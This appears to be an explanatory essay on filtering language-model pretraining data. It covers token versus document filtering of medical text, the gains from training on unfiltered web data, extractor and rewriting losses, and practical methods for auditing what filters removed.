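The experiment that removed the most useful knowledge, reported in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), did so deliberately. Rathi and Radford wanted to study removing dangerous abilities, but their models were too small to have any, so they removed medicine instead and tried to preserve biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared deleting whole documents about medicine with deleting only the medical tokens.

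A token filter can remove a dangerous passage without deleting the rest of the document. If ten gardening articles of 1,000 words each contain a 30-word passage on pesticide poisoning, a document filter must either delete all 10,000 words or let the model learn from the 300 dangerous ones. A token filter can remove those 300 and keep the other 9,700.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical words in two ways. In the first, called loss masking, the model still receives the medical words as context but doesn't learn to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces each medical word, so the model never receives it. A small classifier identifies the medical words. It uses the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

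To compare the methods fairly, the researchers varied the strictness of each filter so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently removed less knowledge of biology. It still slightly lowered the largest models' scores on biology questions, but not their scores on other sciences and the humanities.

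Token filtering also removed medical knowledge more thoroughly than document filtering did. With placeholders, Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

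So token filtering keeps more of the knowledge around a subject than document filtering does, but less of the subject itself. A document filter leaves in sentences about poisoning that appear in articles on gardening, cooking and childcare, and a model can learn a little from them. A good token filter removes those sentences too. This helps a developer who is sure that the whole subject is dangerous, but if the subject includes rare knowledge that somebody will need, the model will have even less of it.

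Rathi and Radford asked their largest models common health questions and had another model grade the replies. Models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness than those trained without it. Some of their replies were repetitive, but others were fluent and wrong. When asked about dry lips, one model named cancer and heart disease as possible causes. A user could not tell from the style of that answer that the model had been kept from learning medicine.

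### Recognising a subject without knowing it

These results seem to conflict, since filtering toxic text made models worse at identifying it and harder to correct, while filtering dangerous knowledge worked and did little visible damage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because dangerous knowledge is a matter of what a model knows, while toxicity is a propensity. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can keep them out. A tendency to be abusive doesn't require precise facts, and a model can learn it from ordinary words or be provoked into it by them.

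Rathi and Radford tested how well filtered models still recognise the subject removed from their training data. Simple classifiers using the activations of filtered models could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well as those using the unfiltered model's, and the gap closed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models have learned to separate words they trained on from words they didn't. That distinction would not identify toxic text, because most of its words also appear in harmless text.

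This ability was enough for a simple safe behaviour. The team trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed declined other questions almost as often as health questions.

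The filtered models could be taught to recognise medical questions, but distinctions within medicine were much harder for them. When the team repeated the classifier test with papers on neurology and on infectious disease, the models struggled to tell the two apart.

### From lost knowledge to missed emergencies

None of these experiments tested whether a filtered model fails to notice that a user is being abused, is thinking of self-harm, has swallowed something poisonous or faces an unusual emergency. The closest evidence comes from the tests of toxicity identification, which used hateful and offensive statements, and from the tests with common health questions. Any claim about harm in these cases is inferred from the losses that were measured, and the inference is stronger for some cases than for others.

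Abuse is probably the topic where concern is most justified, because survivors' accounts contain the insults and threats that toxicity filters detect. A model trained without such text could plausibly be worse at recognising a threat that someone quotes when asking for help. However, the measured losses were a few per cent at most, and they were for isolated statements, whereas a user in a conversation can explain what happened.

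Self-harm also seems more analogous to toxicity than to medicine. A person in danger may use no clinical words and instead write about being a burden or giving away a pet. If a filter has removed many of the discussions in which people use such phrases seriously, the training data still contains the words, but mostly in harmless settings. The model then can't use unfamiliar vocabulary as a warning sign, although it apparently could with medicine. None of these studies measured this effect, which is a reason to test it.

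A model needs factual knowledge to recognise poisoning, and a filter is more likely to remove that knowledge if it targets a closely related subject. Some industrial chemicals and pesticides act on the body much as chemical weapons do, so documents on treating exposure to them may share technical terms with documents on the weapons. A rule like the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which deletes a document if it contains two listed terms, could remove both. A classifier that considers context should do better. Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest it does for ordinary chemistry, but they didn't include clinical toxicology.

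A filtered model could learn to send every medical question to a doctor, which is far safer than inventing an answer. But if it cannot distinguish between branches of medicine, it may also be unable to tell which questions are urgent, and unusual emergencies are the hardest to judge. This goes beyond the evidence, because Rathi and Radford tested branches of medicine, not urgency. They also removed medical text from the training data as completely as they could, which no developer of a general assistant would do.

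Small losses could still matter when a chatbot has many users. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people mention the signs of an overdose to a chatbot, and filtering lowers the share of these messages that it recognises from 95% to 93%. It would then miss 700 of them instead of 500. Whether this led to harm would depend on other safeguards, such as a separate classifier that detects emergencies, and on whether the person had anyone else to ask.

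The harm that filtering prevents should also be weighed. A model that knows less about biological threats may reduce a small risk of an enormous disaster, and a developer could reasonably accept some loss of related knowledge in return. The evidence so far gives little reason to think this loss has to be large, but it does support measuring the loss on the cases that matter as well as on exams.

### Restoring what the filter removed

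The lost knowledge may matter little if a developer can restore it later. OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it chose to remove too many images rather than too few. The evidence largely supports it for factual knowledge, which is easiest to restore by supplying the facts in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. O'Brien, the lead author, regards this as a serious weakness of filtering as a safeguard, because a user can supply what the developer left out, either in the prompt or through further training. The same methods are useful for restoring harmless knowledge that a filter removed by accident.

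The questions, however, only tested whether a model could find an answer in a short passage that somebody had already selected. A user who mentions an odd symptom in passing won't supply a passage on toxicology. A model with a search tool could find one, but it would first have to recognise that the symptom calls for a search, and it may not. Search is therefore more useful for answering a direct question than for catching a danger the user hasn't noticed.

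Further training can restore more, but it takes more resources. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on biomedical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders needed roughly nine times as much text to catch up as the model trained with whole documents removed. They argue that a developer could still restore the excluded material fairly efficiently, without training from scratch, and offer the fuller version to trusted users. Predicting medical papers well doesn't guarantee sound advice, and they didn't report whether the restored models answered health questions correctly.

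Later training has helped less with recognising toxicity. In the experiments with 28 models, training on labelled examples of toxic text didn't remove the disadvantage of having filtered it out earlier. Li and colleagues found that preference training worked much better on models that had seen some toxic text in pretraining. Both studies suggest that a modest amount of later training doesn't close the gap, though neither rules out that a larger amount would.

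A different approach is to keep the dangerous material in the data and control where the model stores what it learns from it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the company AE Studio, that adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, only the virology group changes. The developer can later keep or delete each group, so one training run with four subjects gives 16 possible versions of the model.

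In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed the subject about as well as filtering the data. A hospital could in principle receive a version of the model that kept its knowledge of virology. But the tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic had not used the method in any of its Claude models. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

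All these repairs require someone to know there is a gap, so they are of little use when material is removed silently. O'Brien and colleagues described their filters and released their models, but withheld the deleted documents as a precaution. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright concerns.

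## What happens when discarded data is put back

A developer who doesn't filter the data has no discarded cases to put back. Mohri and colleagues tested this option in 2026 and concluded that, with enough computing power, using no filter beats every filter they tried.

### Training on everything

The team drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the Common Crawl text behind DCLM-Baseline and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, some for up to 100 billion tokens, so training went through the same text many times. The last column below shows how many times a run of 10 billion tokens would go through each version.

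| Version | Share kept | Tokens | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Common-words rule only | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| Repetition rule only | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English filter only | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| All the rules | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| Rules, deduplication and quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million | 711 |

Mohri and colleagues wanted to know the best result each dataset could give at any cost. For a dataset D, they looked for

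L*(D) = the lowest loss over all M and N

where M is the number of parameters and N the length of training. In practice, they increased both until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of computing power.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on filtered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that for four of the five filters. From 330 million parameters up, models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually beat those trained on any filtered version, and larger models did so sooner. The unfiltered pool was the worst choice when little compute was available, but it produced the lowest loss, 3.37, with a one-billion-parameter model.

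The unfiltered pool contains everything in the filtered versions, plus the data the filters removed. In runs this long, the removed data only took the place of training on the same good pages for the hundredth time. The strictest version was so small that the comparison might have been unfair, so the team repeated the test with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text. The pool still gave better results, given a large enough model and enough training.

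Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, made a similar comparison with the length of training held fixed. One pass over unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over strictly filtered text. Filtered text was better when the number of passes was the same, and they expect a moderate filter with some repetition to beat both extremes. They also found that repetition harms mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, sooner than ordinary ones. Many recent large models use this design, but Mohri and colleagues tested none that do, so strict filtering may harm such models more than their results suggest.

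Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to the pool. One was random made-up words, which did less harm as the models grew. The other was extra web pages with their words in random order. With 330 million parameters and enough training, most of the models trained on the pool plus shuffled pages did better than the one trained on the pool alone, probably because a shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris" together.

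### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

Mohri and colleagues repeated the experiment with samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate when the full 240-trillion-token pool would become the best choice. They compared only the raw text and the version that had passed all the rules. A one-billion-parameter model had to train on the smallest sample about once, a two-billion-token sample about three times, and the largest about ten times before the raw text gave better results. With an 80-million-parameter model, the raw text never gave better results on the largest sample.

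The team then extended the trend to the full pool in two ways. One assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumed four passes over the data. Both gave about 10^30 operations. The usual approximation for the cost of training is

C = 6 × M × N

with N counted in tokens. By that formula, the first method implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that reads the pool some 40 times, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters that reads it four times. The two methods agree on the cost but describe very different models.

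This estimate is a long extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. The estimated compute is about 2,000 times the paper's figure for the largest training runs and ten times a forecast the paper cites for 2030. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, roughly what it took for raw text to outperform filtered text on the largest sample, takes 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a billionth of the estimate.

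The full pool also contains far more duplicates than a small sample, so each added page brings less new material, although Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change the general conclusion. The estimate covers only one set of filtering rules, and a better filter might outperform raw text for longer, or indefinitely.

### What a lower average loss says about rare pages

The main measure was the average loss on three datasets: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a language model. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, and FineWeb-Edu with a classifier for educational text. This makes the main result more impressive, because text that filters remove helped models predict the kind of text that filters keep. But the result is poor evidence about rare cases, because those filters would have removed many of them from the test data too.

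An average loss, like an average test score, can also hide worse results on rare pages. It hid a weakness in the model trained on shuffled pages. That 330-million-parameter model, trained with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text, had a lower average loss than one trained on the pool alone, but its loss was no lower on the first word of a document, where it could not tell whether the page was shuffled.

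The paper's theory gives a reason to expect small models to do worse on rare pages when nobody filters the data. It describes a simple model that must learn several separate tasks but has room for only r of them. Apart from unavoidable noise, its lowest possible error is

σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(ρ)

where the σ² values measure how much each of the ρ components of the problem contributes, in descending order. If the tasks have nothing in common, each task's σ² is its frequency multiplied by the strength of its signal. A model that is too small therefore gets the lowest average error by giving up the tasks that contribute least, which will often be the rarest.

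Suppose that ordinary prose makes up 60% of the data, keyword spam 39% and notes on rare diseases 1%, and that the signal in each is equally strong. A model with room for two tasks learns prose and spam. If a filter removes the spam and keeps the notes, the same model learns prose and the notes. If the filter also removes the notes, no model trained on the filtered data can learn them, but a larger model trained on all the data can. Putting discarded data back may therefore help a large model learn rare cases but make a small model worse at them.

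Pages put back into the training data may also be wrong. Mohri and colleagues treat a large model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. A filter therefore helps only if it keeps right examples at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose 30 forum posts correctly describe a drug's side effect and three polished sales pages deny it. The right answer has 91% of the votes. If a quality classifier keeps only three of the posts but all three sales pages, the right answer's share falls to 50%.

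To see how common wrong pages are, the team searched Common Crawl for pages matching exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was higher in the other three subjects. This is reassuring about facts that appear in exams, but when only two pages mention a fact, one wrong page is half the evidence about it.

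### Pages and tables lost at text extraction

Some material disappears before any filter runs. Developers use a program called an extractor to take the text out of a page's HTML, and most use the same one for the whole web. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extractors (resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText) on the same pages and put the results through the same DCLM filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. On about a quarter of the larger websites, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages, so the choice of extractor can determine whether most of a site's pages are kept.

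Combining the pages from all three extractors, with looser quality thresholds for two of them, produced 71% more text than resiliparse alone. After another round of deduplication, the gain was up to 58%. Average test scores hardly changed. Loosening the quality threshold with a single extractor gave a similar amount of text but slightly lower scores, though differences this small may be due to chance.

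An extractor can also keep a page but delete the part that matters. jusText recognises prose by common words such as "the", so it generally deletes tables. A page count would not reveal this, because a drug leaflet without its dosage table still counts as one page. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) chose jusText for a large Nvidia dataset because it gave 28.6% more highly rated text than trafilatura. Even small cuts can remove useful text. Li and colleagues, who built DCLM-Baseline, note that resiliparse keeps roughly 10% more text than trafilatura, including section titles and dates.

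Li, Gardner and colleagues measured the effect on models directly for tables. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on text, a fifth of which came from pages with data tables. On questions about tables, the model scored 11.9% when resiliparse had extracted those pages, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A model that trained for twice as long without the extra pages scored 1.1%.

The team also improved an existing model, DCLM-7B, which was trained on DCLM-Baseline. It almost matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on standard tests (56.0 against 56.5) but scored only 5.0% on tables, against Llama's 29.3%. The team repeated the last phase of its training with table pages added, then averaged the new model's parameters with the old one's. The table score rose to 22.4%, while the standard score fell slightly to 55.7. Since DCLM's own extractor keeps tables, the weakness probably came from having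 too few table pages in the data. This result is better evidence of a gain on rare cases than a lower average loss would be, because the team measured the kind of data they were trying to restore. However, tables are easy to find by their HTML code, and most rare cases are harder to identify.

### Looser rules and second opinions

Developers can also recover pages by correcting the rules. Li and colleagues at Meituan, who built CuraWeb, found that the standard rules kept only 32.6% of their documents. One rule rejects text in which too few characters are letters, which removes pages full of formulas. The team dropped five rules, including the common-words rule, and relaxed three others. Pages that a classifier identifies as mathematics, science and engineering, or code skip the rules, but an unusual page in law or local history must still pass the remaining rules, with the looser thresholds.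 These changes raised the share kept to 87.3%, although a later model-based filter then removed about a third of those documents.

Su and colleagues found that the usual rules removed 18.1% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, so they applied the rules only to lower-rated pages. A model trained on the resulting data scored two points higher on the MMLU exam questions than one trained on data filtered with no rules. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a system that cleans pages so that fewer need to be dropped. The system kept 95% of the pages with a FineWeb-Edu score of 1.0 or more, whereas a standard set of rules kept 70%.

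Quality classifiers also often disagree. Su and colleagues compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in one web snapshot, and only 10% of the pages on either list were on both. They therefore combined three classifiers and gave each page the best of its three ratings. This raised the share of text rated highly to 25%, compared with 9% to 14% for the classifiers separately. A page with an unusual style can now pass if any one of the three rates it highly, but the method doesn't help kinds of pages that all three rate poorly.

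### Sorting the low-scored pages

In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) looked for useful web pages among those with lower scores. Amazon, their employer, divides its web collection into 200 levels by quality score, and production models use mainly the top level. The team labelled pages on 14 traits, including two new ones, timeliness and cultural specificity. Timeliness runs from breaking news to "completely evergreen" material such as scientific laws. Cultural specificity runs from local notices to "completely universal" material such as mathematics.

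They tested combinations of these labels on the nine levels just below the top. The best combination kept pages that were completely evergreen, required at least intermediate reasoning and were above the level of a general audience. Models trained on these pages had 10.9% lower loss on mathematics problems and 13.7% lower loss on coding than models trained on the top level, but did slightly worse on MMLU.

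The method finds useful data that a single score misses, but it recovers little of the rare material. The best combination kept only 10.3% of the second tier, and its timeliness condition excludes pages about disease outbreaks, product recalls and recent changes in the law. Varshney and colleagues separately tested keeping only universal pages, which would exclude pages about regional customs and national regulations. This slightly worsened the MMLU result, which they attribute to lost material on law, social science and regional history. The other four tests covered only mathematics and coding, so they were very unlikely to reveal a loss of local knowledge.

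A developer could use the same labels to find pages instead of removing them. Varshney and colleagues suggest that in languages other than English, cultural specificity could help to find local knowledge that English sources lack. A developer could also filter less strictly. When Varshney and colleagues let less durable pages make up a quarter of the training text, mathematics performance improved by 7.8%, compared with 11.8% for evergreen pages alone.

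### Rewriting instead of removing

Some teams have a language model rewrite low-scored pages. Su and colleagues turned 403 billion tokens of their worst text into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia. A model trained with the rewritten pages averaged 54.0 over ten tests, compared with 52.5 for one trained with the originals, but its MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that rewriting introduced false information, and did not check the new text against the old. Both models trained on some version of the low-scored pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting them is better than dropping them.

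Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, compared rewriting pages with dropping them. They had a 70-billion-parameter model identify each page's purpose and write an improved version, then kept only the top 10% of the rewritten pages, as ranked by a separate quality classifier. Adding these to the usual filtered text raised the average score over 22 tests by 1.0 to 2.5 points, with the largest gain at the largest model size. About 82% of the added texts came from pages that the quality filter would have discarded. If pages are about equally long, roughly one discarded page in 11 was put back in rewritten form.

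Pages that are rewritten and put back may have lost what made them unusual. The rewritten text contained fewer distinct pairs of words than the original web text. Nguyen and colleagues also let the model fill gaps and expand on points, and it changed the content most when a page was short or listed unrelated items. They report that adding the rewritten text improved scores on tests of truthfulness and knowledge. But the rewriting model was probably trained on few documents about any rare subject, so its additions are least reliable on those subjects, where the original pages are also hardest to replace.

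Su and colleagues noticed that their model left out more detail as passages got longer, so they split pages into short segments. They also discarded rewritten passages of fewer than 50 tokens, which could easily include a one-line warning about a drug.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a small model to rewrite text more faithfully. They rewarded it for higher quality scores and for keeping the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. In a sample of 30,000 pages, its rewrites kept 95% of the original key points. They omitted up to 92% fewer key points than rewrites by models that had only been given instructions. Faithfulness also improved the models trained on the rewrites. Without the faithfulness rewards, a 400-million-parameter model's average score fell from 21.7 to 19.5.

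The remaining 5% of key points were missing or contradicted, and the study doesn't report whether unusual details were more likely to be among them. The reward for preserving meaning probably can't prevent errors in such details. It reaches its maximum once a general measure of similarity reaches 0.65, and the rewritten pages averaged 0.75. Changing a dose would hardly affect that measure, so a developer could check numbers separately, as with deduplication, or train on both the original and rewritten pages.

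### What returning data costs

Most developers don't have the computing power to train on everything, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important whenever computing is the limit. Varshney and colleagues found that training on some kinds of page made models worse at mathematics. Rewriting also takes computing power, because a language model must process every page. Yu and Xiong's small model processed pages up to 87 times faster than the 70-billion-parameter one.

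Putting discarded pages back also returns the material that content filters are meant to remove. The loss figures in Mohri and colleagues' study don't measure whether models trained on the full pool write more abuse, reveal more personal details or know more about weapons. Li, Gardner and colleagues warn that combining extractors may bring in more harmful, private and copyrighted text, and recommend keeping strong content filters. The CuraWeb team uses such a filter, which removes any page whose safety score is too low, however well it scores on writing, coherence and completeness. If the classifier wrongly scored a survivor's account as unsafe, the account would still be removed, even if it had passed every other filter.

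## How to audit what a filter removed

A developer who has discarded most of a web crawl needs to know what the discarded part contained before deciding what to put back. An audit can simply count what was removed, or it can also test whether the removal changed the model. The steps below are in rough order of the resources they require. Most depend on the first, because rejected records can't be studied unless the pipeline kept or listed them.

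### Log every decision and keep some rejects

For each rejected record, the pipeline should log an identifier, the filter that rejected it, the score and the threshold. A team can use the scores to calculate, without rerunning the filter, how many more records a looser threshold would have kept. But recording the score is optional in the toolkit that NVIDIA's *Classifier and Heuristic Quality Filtering* describes, so a developer can drop every page under 80 words without recording their lengths.

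In August 2026, a Vietnamese web project published *vitweb rejects*, a log of the pages its crawler rejected. Each row gives the stage, the reason and the measurements behind the decision, such as how repetitive the page was and the limit it exceeded. The log's 25.4 million rows take up 4.6 GB, or about 180 bytes each. At that rate, a log covering all 200 billion documents at the start of the DCLM pipeline would need about 36 TB, roughly 4% of the size of the text.

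The Vietnamese log leaves out the text of the pages, partly because some site owners had asked crawlers not to keep it. A reviewer must download a rejected page again to read it, if it still exists. Where the law allows, a team should therefore also store the full text of a random sample of rejects from each filter. It should add a larger sample of records that only just failed, because a small change in the threshold would bring them back.

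The two samples need different weights in any overall estimate. Suppose a filter rejects a billion records, 50 million of them close to the threshold, and reviewers read 10,000 from each part. They find that 20% of the close cases and 2% of the others were mistakes. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 11%, but weighting each part by its true size gives 2.9%. (The annotators' 88.5% in the 2026 audit came from a similarly unbalanced sample.)

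Even a complete log shows only the first filter each record failed, because a removed record never reaches the later filters. If a team relaxes its language filter to recover English pages with many foreign names, the common-words rule may remove the same pages. To find out in advance, the team can run a random sample of raw records through every filter without deleting any. For deduplication, the log should also identify the copy that was kept, so that a reviewer can check whether the removed copy had a different dose or date.

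Some removed items are too dangerous or too private to store, such as sexual images of children or details a hospital has masked. For these, a team can log only the number of items removed in each category.

### Flagging instead of deleting: the ozone hole

A popular story from the 1980s seems to show what happens when a filter deletes unusual data. According to the story, NASA's software threw out the very low ozone readings its satellite took over Antarctica, so British scientists discovered the ozone hole first, in May 1985.

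Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, printed a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who explained that the software never deleted readings, contrary to the popular story. It flagged those below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead) as possible errors, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. When the team processed the October 1983 data in the middle of 1984, they noticed a sudden increase in flags. McPeters traced the popular story to a colleague who had not been involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

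The team then compared the satellite's readings with those from the South Pole, the only ground station whose data it had. The station was reporting a normal 300 units, which was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that in October 1984, new readings from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper came out, but did not present the results until August 1985.

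McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, but their main points have independent support. *What did NASA know?* (2017), by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, attributes the delay to poor communication between research groups, not to overconfidence in an algorithm. Schmidt had often told the popular version himself before he looked into it. Joseph Farman, who led the British study, was more critical of the flagging. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he recalled that the system flagged about 70% of the October data without alerting anyone.

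NASA had kept the flagged readings, so the team could recalculate them after extending its software to cover lower ozone levels. A data pipeline can likewise mark records as rejected and keep them in storage. It can also raise an alarm when a filter's rejection rate jumps for one source, language or month. The later steps of an audit compare the filter's decisions with a reference, which may itself be wrong, as the South Pole readings were.

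### Estimate retention for each slice

To estimate a slice's retention rate, a team takes a random sample of raw records, identifies those that belong to the slice and counts how many survived the filter. The estimate needs a confidence interval because samples of rare records are small. If six of 20 records survive, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%. If the filter keeps 50% of all records, this result doesn't show that it treats the slice differently. If 120 of 400 survive, the interval narrows to between 26% and 35%, which is clearly below 50%.

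When a sample contains no records of some kind, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If a share p of the rejects is of that kind, the chance that a random sample of n rejects contains none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 rejects and find no case notes about rare diseases. Up to about 0.1% of all rejects could still be such notes, which is a million records if the filter rejected a billion. If the kept data contains 50,000 of these notes, reviewers can't tell from the sample whether the filter kept all of them or fewer than 5%. They would need to sample three million rejects to lower the limit from a million records to 1,000.

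Lawyers have the same difficulty when software sorts documents in a lawsuit. To estimate how much the software missed, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case where the court considered such a test a reasonable and proportionate way to look for documents that the agreed keywords had missed. But ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* warns that random sampling becomes more burdensome as relevant documents get rarer.

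A targeted search takes much less work. Suppose a team searches the billion rejected records for the names of rare diseases and gets 200,000 matches. Reviewers read 400 of these at random and consider 300 valid. The team can then estimate that the filter removed about 150,000 valid records that name a rare disease, give or take 8,500. The true loss may be much larger, because the search misses records in which patients describe their symptoms without naming the disease.

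Slice figures also depend on correct labels. As the checks on African American English in C4 showed, most of the documents that a dialect model labels with the highest confidence may not be in the dialect. And if a team calculates 95% intervals for 100 slices, about five will miss the true rate by chance, so the team should check the most extreme results on a fresh sample before relying on them.

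### Send known records through the pipeline

A team can also test the pipeline with records it knows are valid. It might collect 300 pages of one kind, such as drug leaflets with dosage tables, add them to the raw crawl and count how many survive each stage. If all 300 survive, the pipeline probably loses fewer than 1% of pages like them, by the rule of three. The test needs little computing, and most of the work is in choosing the pages. They should come from several sources and include untidy examples, since well-edited leaflets alone would give too favourable a result.

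The pages should enter the pipeline as HTML, before text extraction, because an extractor can delete a table but keep the rest of the page. The team should therefore also compare the surviving text with the original. Adding pairs of leaflets that differ only in a dose would also test deduplication.

Adding test records can change how the filter behaves. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese Wikipedia text to an English corpus, their filter classed nearly all of the text as extreme when there was little of it, but not when there was a lot. A team that added thousands of pages in a rare dialect might therefore see them survive, even though the filter would remove the few such pages in the original crawl. To avoid this, the team can calculate the filter's word frequencies and thresholds from the original crawl and hold them fixed while scoring the test records.

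If a test page came from the public web, the crawl may already contain it, and deduplication will rightly delete one of the copies. The team should look for a surviving copy before counting the page as lost. If it plans to test the model with the test pages, or with questions based on them, it should also remove those pages before training.

### Compare kept and raw data with a classifier

The steps so far require someone to name a slice in advance. A classifier trained to distinguish kept records from raw ones can reveal losses that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI trained such a classifier to reweight the filtered training data for DALL·E 2, but an auditor can use one to see how the two collections differ. If a simple classifier based on word counts does better than chance, the words with the largest weights show what the filter favours and what it removes.

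Classifiers can pick up differences that people miss. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a 160-million-parameter model to tell C4 from FineWeb. The model was right about 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%. Training used 160 million tokens from each dataset, so the method takes little compute by the standards of pretraining.

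Some of the differences were mainly in formatting. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. DCLM-Baseline was especially easy to recognise because its text extractor often puts line breaks between sentences. An auditor should therefore use the same extractor for the raw and kept text and strip the formatting from both, or the classifier may mostly detect layout differences.

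A classifier's overall accuracy at telling raw pages from kept ones doesn't reveal whether a filter has removed something rare. Suppose a filter deletes every page in a dialect that makes up one in 10,000 raw pages, and removes other pages at random. In a test with equal numbers of raw and kept pages, a classifier that recognised the dialect perfectly and guessed at random on the rest would be right 50.0025% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The auditor has to look at the classifier's individual features and at the raw pages it scores as least likely to be in the kept data.

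*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another way to list the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a model that splits a language model's internal representation of a text into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. The method calculates the share of documents in each dataset that contain each feature, then lists the features whose shares differ most. In tests on model outputs, it found bigger differences than a language model did when asked to describe them, and it cost less.

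Ranking features by the difference between their shares of documents before and after filtering favours common features. If a filter reduces a feature from 0.03% of documents to 0.001%, it has removed nearly all of that material, but the difference is only 0.029 percentage points. A common feature that goes from 40% to 45% would rank far above it. An audit of rare cases should also rank features by the ratio of the two shares, leaving out those that appear in too few documents for a reliable ratio.

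### Search the raw data as well as the finished dataset

Once the team has a suspicion, it can look for examples with a corpus search tool. What's In My Big Data, the toolkit that produced the C4 toxicity figures cited earlier, counts and searches text in several large open datasets. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. Both can help explain what a model learned.

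Tools for searching training data are much less useful for finding what a filter removed than what it kept, because most index only the finished dataset. If a search for a rare disease returns nothing, the web may have had no pages about it, the crawler may have missed them, or a filter may have deleted them. Some newer tools, such as Infini-gram mini, also index recent Common Crawl snapshots, so users can tell some of these cases apart by comparing the raw crawl with the finished dataset. The comparison works only if the index covers the same snapshots that the dataset was built from.

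A few developers publish enough for outsiders to make that comparison. Penedo and colleagues released both the final FineWeb2 dataset and a version from before the quality rules were applied. That earlier version had already been through language detection and deduplication, so it can't be used to find what those steps removed. The file list for Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* also has a separate folder of removed documents for at least one small language.

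Indexing a whole crawl takes a lot of storage, but a team can index just its random sample of raw records, which is enough for anything except the rarest material. Word searches also find only the phrases that someone thinks to try, so a search for a textbook's description of a rash may miss a patient's description that shares no words with it.

### Ask people who know the subject

Judging whether a record was wrongly removed usually requires someone who understands its content. A pharmacist may recognize a dosage table that a general annotator would take for a list of abbreviations. Reviewers should read kept and rejected records mixed together, without knowing which are which, and two people should read at least some of the same records so the team can measure how often they agree. The team should judge whether a rejected record is valid separately from whether losing it matters, since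 the kept data may contain a hundred close copies of a valid page.

One reviewer needs 100 hours to read 3,000 rejected records at two minutes each. The earlier steps identify the slices with the lowest retention, so the reviewer can focus on those.

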